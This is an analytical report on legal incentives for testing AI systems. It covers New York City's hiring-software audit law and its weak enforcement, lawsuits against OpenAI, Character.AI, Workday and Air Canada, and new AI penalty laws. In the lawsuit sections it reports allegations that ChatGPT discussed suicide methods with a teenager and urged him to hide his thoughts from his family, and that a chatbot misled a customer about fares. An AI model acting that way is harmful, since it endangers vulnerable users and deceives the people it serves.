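New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job candidates, or employees seeking promotion, in the city. They may use the software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and they have published a summary of the results on their website. They must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they will use the software, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. These duties fall on the deployer, although most employers rent the software from a vendor, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of the law's first months.

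The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, sets out the audit requirements in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor cannot have helped to develop or use the software, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The audit compares men with women, racial and ethnic groups with one another, and combinations such as Black women with white men. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward, by the highest selection rate of any group.

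In the department's example, 412 of 797 white applicants move forward, the highest rate of any racial group, and so do 170 of 390 Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is

(170/390) ÷ (412/797) = 43.6% ÷ 51.7% = 0.84.

A common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The ratio is unreliable for small groups. In the same example, 7 of 17 Native American women move forward, for a ratio of 0.79 compared with white men, and one more success would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the employer must still publish that group's size and selection rate.

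When software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. In the department's example, a program rates "culture fit", and only 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. The city's fixed formula makes it harder to choose an easy test, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer that published the 0.33 result could keep using the program under that law, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

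An employer that has never used the software can also rely on an audit of other employers' applicants, who may be quite different from its own. Once it has its own data, it must either contribute that data to a shared audit or commission a separate one.

### How the fines add up

Under the law, an employer owes up to $500 for a first violation and for each other violation on the same day, and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using unaudited software is a separate violation, and so is each failure to give a candidate a required notice.

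New York City's *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule* sets standard fines of $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each one after that. A violation generally counts as a second one only if the employer has admitted, settled or lost a case over the same provision in the previous two years. An employer caught after a year without an audit might therefore owe $375 for each day rather than $1,500. The table shows how the total fine depends on the way violations are counted, for an employer that used unaudited software every day for a year and failed to notify 10,000 candidates.

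| What the city counts | Violations | Total at $375 each | Total at $1,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The use of the software, once | 1 | $375 | $1,500 |
| Each day of use | 365 | $136,875 | $547,500 |
| Each candidate without a notice | 10,000 | $3.75 million | $15 million |

Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and consider it unclear whether the law counts violations by system, applicant or job posting. The last row is based on a literal reading of the wording about notices. If the city read it the same way, the largest penalty would be for leaving out the notices, which are the cheapest requirement to meet because one notice on the employer's careers page is enough for every candidate.

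Suppose an audit costs $20,000. The next table multiplies each of three possible fines for a missing audit by the chance that the city imposes it in a given year.

| Chance of a fine | Expected cost of a single $375 fine | Expected cost at $375 a day | Expected cost at $1,500 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4 | $1,369 | $5,475 |
| 5% | $19 | $6,844 | $27,375 |
| 15% | $56 | $20,531 | $82,125 |
| 50% | $188 | $68,438 | $273,750 |

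The audit is worth its price once the chance of a fine exceeds about 15% at $375 a day, or 4% at $1,500 a day. If the audit cost only $5,000, those thresholds would fall to about 4% and 1%. Neither audit would be worth buying to avoid a single $375 fine, even if detection were certain. The thresholds assume that violations accumulate for a full year. An employer that expected a warning before a fine could wait for the warning and then commission the audit.

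### What the students found

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues confirmed that 18 of the employers had audit reports and 13 had notices, including 11 that had both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had reports and 12 had notices.

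The sample came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or restaurants. The researchers also added employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot study, which probably raised the share of sampled employers with audit reports.

Still, an employer without a report has not necessarily broken the law. The department's rule covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way. Suppose two employers rent the same program for scoring CVs. The first gives the score 40% of the weight, and the interview and the candidate's experience 30% each, so that employer needs an audit. The second gives the score 30% and the other two factors 35% each, so it does not need one. Job seekers cannot see these weights, and neither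 employer has to tell the city how it decided whether the law applied.

This narrow definition came from the department. The council's law covers software that "substantially" assists a decision, which could easily include a score with a 30% weight.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is violating the law. An employer with no published report may not use such software, or may use it in a way the rule does not cover. It may also be unaware of the law, be using the software while it looks for an auditor, or have decided not to publish an unfavourable audit. The students could also have missed something. They did not apply for jobs, so they would not have seen notices that employers emailed to applicants.

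When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audits the students had not found. One company said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for New York jobs to comply. It avoided the penalty this way, much as some technology companies did by keeping face-recognition features out of Illinois.

Some of the published audits may have involved little work by the employer. There were only 13 different reports among the 18, because some employers had posted the same report as their vendor. Wright and colleagues interpret the rule as requiring each employer to publish its own report.

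### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department mostly waited for complaints, and its head told the City Council that it had not received a significant number (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two complaints in two years.

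The small number of complaints does not show that violations were rare, because rejected applicants may not know that software was involved, and even those who knew had difficulty complaining. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's telephone helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

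The department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations involving the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and what the companies had published. According to DLA Piper, the department had not followed its own formal review procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

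The way the department chose those 32 companies may matter more than what it missed. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, explain that the names came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union publications identifying employers that had published audits. This meant the department was checking companies that had at least tried to comply. An employer that published a flawed audit was more likely to be reviewed than one that published nothing, which is the opposite of what a penalty for not testing should achieve.

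Mayuga said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and took an "education-first approach". In its reply to the comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint. Wright and colleagues think the law gives the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the comptroller thinks the law allows it.

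The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described a city AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws.

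The department can check a whole industry without waiting for complaints. In February 2026 it carried out inspections across the city and wrote to more than 270 employment agencies in a week, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP Takes Action to Protect Job Seekers* (2026). That campaign was not about software, and there is no sign of a similar one for Local Law 144 or of any confirmed fine under the law. Timko and Schmidt describe enforcement actions as rare, so the department may have taken some without publicity.

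New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. An earlier bill, New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 1003* (2024), would have created a group to review enforcement and advise on "passing criteria" for hiring software, but it lapsed at the end of the session. A pass mark would have given employers a reason to make the software fairer as well as to measure its fairness.

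### Why so few audits are visible

The evidence for the most obvious explanation, small fines, is weak. Even at $375 a day, a year of fines could cost far more than the assumed price of an audit. But employers have no public cases that show how the city counts violations. A manager who expects one $375 fine will ignore the law, but may comply if they fear fines totaling $547,500.

Low detection is a better-supported explanation, since the department hardly looked at employers that published nothing. But the students searched only about four months after enforcement began, when employers could not be sure how lax it would be. Some may have expected lax enforcement because the department lacked staff and expertise. Others may have been waiting to see what happened, and if so, two years of little enforcement would have reassured them.

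The narrow definition probably explains a good deal, since 23 of the 26 employers that replied said the law did not cover them. But an employer that was breaking the law would have had good reason to say the same, and most employers did not reply. The definition also lets an employer avoid an audit by reducing the weight of a score, or by saying that it has, which costs much less than the audit would.

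Fear of discrimination suits could deter employers from auditing even if audits were free. A published audit gives a rejected applicant a comparison between groups that would otherwise be expensive to obtain, and Local Law 144 expressly preserves applicants' right to sue. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an audit will show a ratio below 0.8, and that publishing such a result adds two percentage points to the chance of losing a $5 million case. The expected cost of publication is then $30,000, more than the assumed price of the audit.

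Nearly all the ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits were above 0.8. Employers with bad results may have kept them private, vendors may have adjusted their software to stay above 0.8, or most of the software may have treated groups fairly to begin with. Employers may also be testing more than they publish. DLA Piper suggests having lawyers review existing audits under privilege, which would normally keep the review hidden from the other side in a lawsuit.

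These explanations can reinforce one another. An employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to decide that the law does not apply, the law's definition often gives it a plausible argument, and the city rarely checks. On present evidence, the definition and the lack of detection seem to matter more than the size of the fine, whose effect the city has barely tested.

A random sample of employers would help to separate these explanations, if the city could require each one to disclose which software it uses and how much weight it gives the output. If most fell outside the rule, the definition would be the main cause. If many were using covered software without an audit, the city could randomly assign each of them one of three letters. One would announce an inspection, one would explain how daily fines add up, and one would offer protection from having a published audit used in court, which would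 need a change in the law. The letter that produced the most new audits would point to the strongest obstacle. The city could also collect unpublished audits in confidence. If their ratios were much lower than those in published audits, that would suggest employers were hiding bad results. Vendors' records might show whether New York employers reduced the weight of automated scores around July 2023 while employers elsewhere did not.

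## Lawsuits and new penalties facing AI deployers

No fine has been confirmed under New York City's law on untested hiring software, so the law offers little evidence of what companies do when they expect to be fined. Lawsuits against AI companies by customers, job applicants, bereaved families and state governments offer more evidence. Several companies changed their products within months of being sued, or even on the same day. Many of the defendants are both developers and deployers, because they run chatbots on models they built themselves.

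### OpenAI and the week of testing

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that the chatbot discussed suicide methods with him and urged him to hide his thoughts from his family. It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing stopped the conversations.

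The complaint partly blames OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o, the model Raine used. Altman allegedly moved up its launch to May 13, 2024, the day before a Google event, and overruled staff who wanted more time to look for dangers. To meet that date, OpenAI allegedly "compressed months of planned safety evaluation into just one week". The lawyers attribute the one-week figure to "reports" rather than to OpenAI's own documents. Another suit, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), repeats the allegation.

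OpenAI told the court that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company also denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death and said the chatbot had directed the teenager more than 100 times to seek help.

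Both accounts of the testing could be true, because a company can test thoroughly and still use the wrong tests. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% when they held longer conversations. Another month of single questions would probably not have exposed this weakness, but a few days of long conversations might have. The staff who called the testing "squeezed" also worked on catastrophic risks, so the missing months of testing may have had little to do with suicide.

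OpenAI may have intended some of the chatbot's behaviour. Until May 2024, its guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. OpenAI then instructed it to encourage distressed users to seek support, and not to "change or quit the conversation". If that instruction contributed to Raine's death, testing might only have shown that the chatbot followed it.

The case also shows that a company's own tests can become evidence against it. OpenAI published the 73.5% score in August 2025 in a report on its next model, GPT-5. The family's lawyers now cite it as proof that the earlier perfect score was an illusion, and they are asking for punitive damages. But the family could have sued even if OpenAI hadn't known about the lower score, because they had a record of the conversations.

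The case was still undecided in December 2026. In February, a judge had ordered courts to handle it together with similar suits, in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco now has 33 of these suits before him, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, the families lose their strict product liability claims and have to prove negligence, which would make the quality of OpenAI's testing much more important. OpenAI also relies on Section 230, a federal law that largely protects websites from liability for what other people post. If courts extended that protection to a chatbot's own answers, most of these claims would fail however poor the testing had been.

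Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, and also of releasing one model after another with too little testing. Florida had sued in June, and its attorney general wants to hold Altman personally liable as well. Iowa's suit adds a separate count over how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents, which could make poor testing itself expensive if Iowa won on it.

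### Character.AI's restrictions and bankruptcy

Character.AI let users, many of them teenagers, talk to invented characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Other families later sued too. Character.AI denied Garcia's allegations, but in May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families for undisclosed sums.

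By then Character.AI had stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s. It announced the ban in October 2025, limited teenagers to two hours a day at first, and ended their access in late November. This was much more expensive than adding a warning message, because it removed the main feature for a whole group of users.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026) reports that the company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million. The lawsuits, the loss of teenage users, and competition from larger companies may each have contributed to the bankruptcy.

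The investment company Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform in December with a bid of more than $32 million, while Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts. The bankruptcy court still had to approve both deals at a hearing on December 7 and 8.

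The sale illustrates the judgment-proof problem. Only $24.7 million of the winning bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), so the two deals would bring in about $45 million. That is less than a fifth of the Tesla verdict, and victims would have to share the proceeds with other creditors, though insurance might cover some claims. Google paid about $2.7 billion for its licence in 2024, before Garcia sued, but much of that went to shareholders.

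Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reports that the buyer belongs to a venture fund that formed it only in November 2026. Unless the fund gives this company more money or insures it well, future victims may also win awards larger than the platform's owner can pay. State officials have focused on privacy instead. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the draft sale contract included none of the nine conditions that 39 states and Washington, D.C., wanted for users' data.

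### What the dates can and cannot prove

Most of the safety changes came soon after a lawsuit, but other pressures were present at the same time.

| Date | Safety change | What happened around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announced crisis-line messages and stricter filters for minors | Garcia sued the same day, and newspapers covered the case |
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers | Two Texas families sued, and the Texas attorney general opened an investigation |
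| August 2025 | OpenAI published plans for stronger safeguards | The Raines sued the same day, and newspapers covered the case |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduced parental controls | The Federal Trade Commission questioned seven chatbot companies, and the Senate held a hearing |
| October–November 2025 | Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s | More families had sued, California had passed a chatbot law, and senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors |
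| February 2026 | OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Seven more parties had sued in November, and most users had moved to newer models |

The two same-day announcements are the least convincing evidence that lawsuits work. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes that OpenAI published its plans on the day the Raines sued. OpenAI could hardly have planned new safeguards in a few hours, so it must have started earlier. It may have known that a lawsuit or a newspaper article was coming, or been responding to other users in distress.

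The best-documented improvement in testing also came before the Raines sued. OpenAI published its GPT-5 report, which included scores from longer conversations, 19 days before the lawsuit. Garcia's case was already under way, so fear of liability could still have played a part. The other changes in the table are restrictions, filters and warnings, which do not show whether either company spent more on testing before release.

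The companies' explanations don't establish whether the lawsuits caused these changes. Character.AI attributed its ban on teenagers' chats to news reports and questions from regulators, but a company with pending lawsuits has good reason not to credit the lawsuits, since doing so could look like an admission. The Raines' lawyers, who have the opposite incentive, call OpenAI's changes cosmetic, partly because parents have to find and turn on the controls themselves. They also point out that Altman announced in October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued, that OpenAI would relax some of its restrictions.

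Press coverage can apparently lead a deployer to add safeguards without a court order. In August 2025 Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm with teenagers, two weeks after Reuters reported that the company's internal rules had allowed the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Senators had also begun to ask questions, but no court had ordered Meta to change anything.

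The strongest evidence that liability has an effect is Character.AI's ban, because the company lost users by imposing it and did so after a judge had rejected most of its attempt to end Garcia's suit. But the ban also came only 16 days after California's new law, which may have contributed to the decision. Researchers could compare chatbot companies that families had sued with similar companies that they had not, but this would understate the effect of liability if the lawsuits also led the second group to improve safety.

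### A software supplier and an airline

Lawsuits can also reach a company that supplies AI to many deployers. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's hiring software, and says all of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday in federal court in California (*Mobley v. Workday*), arguing that the software disadvantages applicants who are Black, disabled or over 40. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed much of the case to continue, because employers may have made Workday their agent by delegating part of their hiring to it.

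In May 2025 Lin let the age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action, which is much like a class action except that people have to sign up to take part. It covers applicants aged 40 or over who have applied since September 2020. The group could be very large, since Workday told the court that its software had processed 1.1 billion rejected applications in that period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

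Making the supplier liable could encourage testing where it protects the most people, because correcting one program would help applicants to thousands of employers. But employers have less reason to test if they expect the supplier to pay. Under federal age discrimination law, employers remain responsible for their own hiring, and claimants who win can recover lost pay, or double that amount if the violation was wilful. Under federal rules, courts should also consider whether an employer assessed how its practice affected older workers, so a test may help in its defence. That test would have to compare applicants by age, however, and New York City's required audit compares them only by sex, race and ethnicity.

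At the other end of the scale, Air Canada lost C$812 to Jake Moffatt. When Moffatt complained in February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used misleading words and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The tribunal ruled a year later, so the complaint alone was enough to get that response. After the ruling, reporters could no longer find the chatbot on the airline's website. Worldwide ridicule probably mattered more to Air Canada than the award did, especially since the airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously.

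### Penalties in the new laws

All these suits rely on laws not written for AI. The table compares them with newer rules, most of which target AI directly.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Who enforces it | Trigger | Sum | Role of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly in force; most duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 or later | National authorities, and the European Commission for general-purpose models | Breach of a duty, even without harm | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches; €35 million or 7% for banned uses | Duty for providers of high-risk systems; deployers have to monitor them |
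| EU revised Product Liability Directive | Covers products released after December 9, 2026 | Injured people, through national courts | Injury, property damage or loss of data caused by a defect | Actual damages, with no EU cap | Not a defence in itself, but missing a safety requirement can count against the company |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | In force since January 2026 | State attorney general | Missing or false safety documents, unreported incidents, or breach of the company's own safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Duty to publish summaries of risk assessments, which the company largely designs |
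| New York's frontier AI law (RAISE Act) | Takes effect in January 2027 | State attorney general | Similar to California's | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Similar to California's |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Takes effect in January 2027 | State attorney general | Failure to give required notices, explanations or human review | Up to $20,000 per violation | Mostly irrelevant |
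| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | In force since January 2026 | Injured users | A violation that causes an injury | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | No general duty; the company needs a procedure for suicidal users |
| Texas's AI law (HB 149) | In force since January 2026 | State attorney general | Intentional misuse, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawful discrimination | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, depending on whether the company can correct it | Possible defence for a company that finds a violation by testing |

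The EU AI Act has the largest fines for deployers, but it puts its main testing duty on providers. The provider of a high-risk system, such as hiring software, has to test it before release against measures chosen in advance. The deployer has to follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, watch for problems and keep records. The maximum fine for neglecting these duties is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €200 million could be fined €15 million rather than €6 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower limit applies. Most customer-service chatbots are not high-risk systems. The main rule for them is that people must know they are talking to AI, and it applies to the provider, so a company that rents its chatbot has few duties under the Act.

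The EU's product liability rules will matter more to a company whose AI injures somebody. They treat software as a product and cover medically recognised psychological harm. They don't cover purely financial losses, so they would not help a passenger who received wrong advice about a fare. The manufacturer usually pays, but a deployer can count as the manufacturer if it puts its own name on a system another company built or substantially modifies it.

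These rules give companies less reason to avoid looking for defects. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but not if it simply failed to look, and member states can remove that defence. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can make the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, skipping a required test could therefore lead to both a fine and a weaker defence in court. A separate proposal to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove would have reached more deployers, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

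The fines in the two frontier laws are small for the companies they cover. Most of the duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of revenue. In California, a developer must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and can be liable for not following it. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but a developer can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. Neither law does much about an ordinary chatbot's mistakes.

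Colorado has moved away from rewarding companies for testing their AI systems. Its 2024 law, which never took effect, would have required deployers to take reasonable care against discrimination and assess their systems every year. It would also have given a defence to companies that found a violation through testing or internal review, corrected it and followed a recognised risk framework. The 2026 replacement mainly requires deployers to tell people about automated decisions and let them ask for human review. That may help rejected applicants, but it gives employers little reason to check whether their software makes good decisions.

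Companion chatbot laws create a stronger threat because users can sue. At $1,000 each, claims by 32,000 injured users would total $32 million, which equals the winning bid for Character.AI's platform, with its 21 million accounts. But users have to show an injury, which Illinois workers did not have to do when their employers scanned their fingerprints. A company could also satisfy parts of the law without much testing, such as by reminding minors every three hours to take a break. However, it must also keep the chatbot from producing suicidal content, and it can hardly know whether its safeguards work in long conversations without testing them. Oregon and Washington have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027.

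### Legal protection for companies that test

Texas already gives companies a defence against state penalties if they discover their own violation through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. Companies that substantially follow the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology can also qualify. The defence does not apply to lawsuits by injured people under other laws.

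Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots is more demanding. A company can gain a defence against some claims by filing a safety policy with the state and following it. The policy must require tests, before release and regularly afterwards, that assess whether the chatbot is any riskier for users than a licensed therapist. Because this standard concerns results, a company cannot meet it just by having a test on file. Someone still has to check the comparison, which would be difficult and expensive to do well.

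Other proposals would protect companies from injured people's claims. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have allowed private organisations to certify AI models under state supervision and given developers of certified models a defence in injury cases. A 2026 Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would protect developers of the most advanced models from claims after a disaster if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

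Supporters argue that companies need to know in advance how much testing is enough. The economic models partly support this argument, since an unpredictable standard can lead companies to test too little or too much. Protection could also make companies less afraid that their test reports will be used as evidence against them. Opponents reply that victims would lose compensation, and that companies would lobby for an easy standard or hire a lenient certifier. The false reports by auditors whom Indian factories had chosen and paid are a good reason to take the risk of lenient certifiers seriously.

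The outcome depends heavily on how demanding the required test is. In the earlier example, an untested chatbot would cost customers $1 million, and a $300,000 programme reduced that harm to $250,000. Suppose all victims can recover their losses unless the company has passed a $50,000 test, which reduces the harm only to $900,000. The company will choose the cheaper test, and the total cost to society will be $950,000, instead of $550,000 with the programme. If protection required the $300,000 programme, the company would complete that instead.

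Protection is worth little to companies that hardly expect to pay damages, so these proposals are more likely to influence a company that fears a suit like the Raines' than one whose customers lose small sums without noticing.

Under a narrower rule, companies that test their systems would be exempt from punitive damages but still liable for actual losses. A deployer could then look for faults without risking extra punishment for finding them, and would still save money by fixing them. The exemption should not cover a company that finds a serious danger and ignores it, or companies could use testing to avoid punitive damages for releasing systems they know are dangerous.

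The RISE Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish technical documentation. The professional would remain responsible for deciding how to use the AI. This resembles the version of De Chiara and colleagues' model in which everyone can see how accurate the system is. In that version, making the operator liable works well. But a hospital would need to know how accurate the tool is for its own patients, and general documentation may not include that information.

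### Federal attempts to override state laws

Companies' duties under state AI laws also depend on whether the federal government overrides those laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to amend a budget bill by removing a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and no general federal override seems to have become law by early December 2026.

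Pressure from Washington may still have had some effect. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 law, and the Justice Department joined the case. Colorado replaced the law in May. As with the chatbot companies, the timing doesn't prove that the pressure caused the change, because businesses and the state's governor had been asking for changes long before the lawsuit.

Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws argue that most companies run one version of an AI system for the whole country, so the strictest state can set the rules for everyone. Small deployers may also struggle to follow dozens of different laws. Opponents reply that Congress has not passed a comparable national standard and that states have acted faster. California, for example, adopted its companion chatbot law within a year of Garcia's lawsuit.

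The effect on testing would depend on which laws Congress overrode. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace burdensome state AI laws while preserving general laws on matters such as fraud and consumer protection. Doing so would remove the frontier laws' modest fines, and probably Texas's defence for companies that test. The largest threats would remain, because New Mexico won penalties against Meta of $375 million in a child-safety case and $25 billion in a privacy case under an ordinary consumer law, and the Raines are suing under ordinary negligence and product-defect rules. An override that also blocked those claims would remove much of a deployer's legal reason to test, unless Congress created its own testing duty and funded enforcement.
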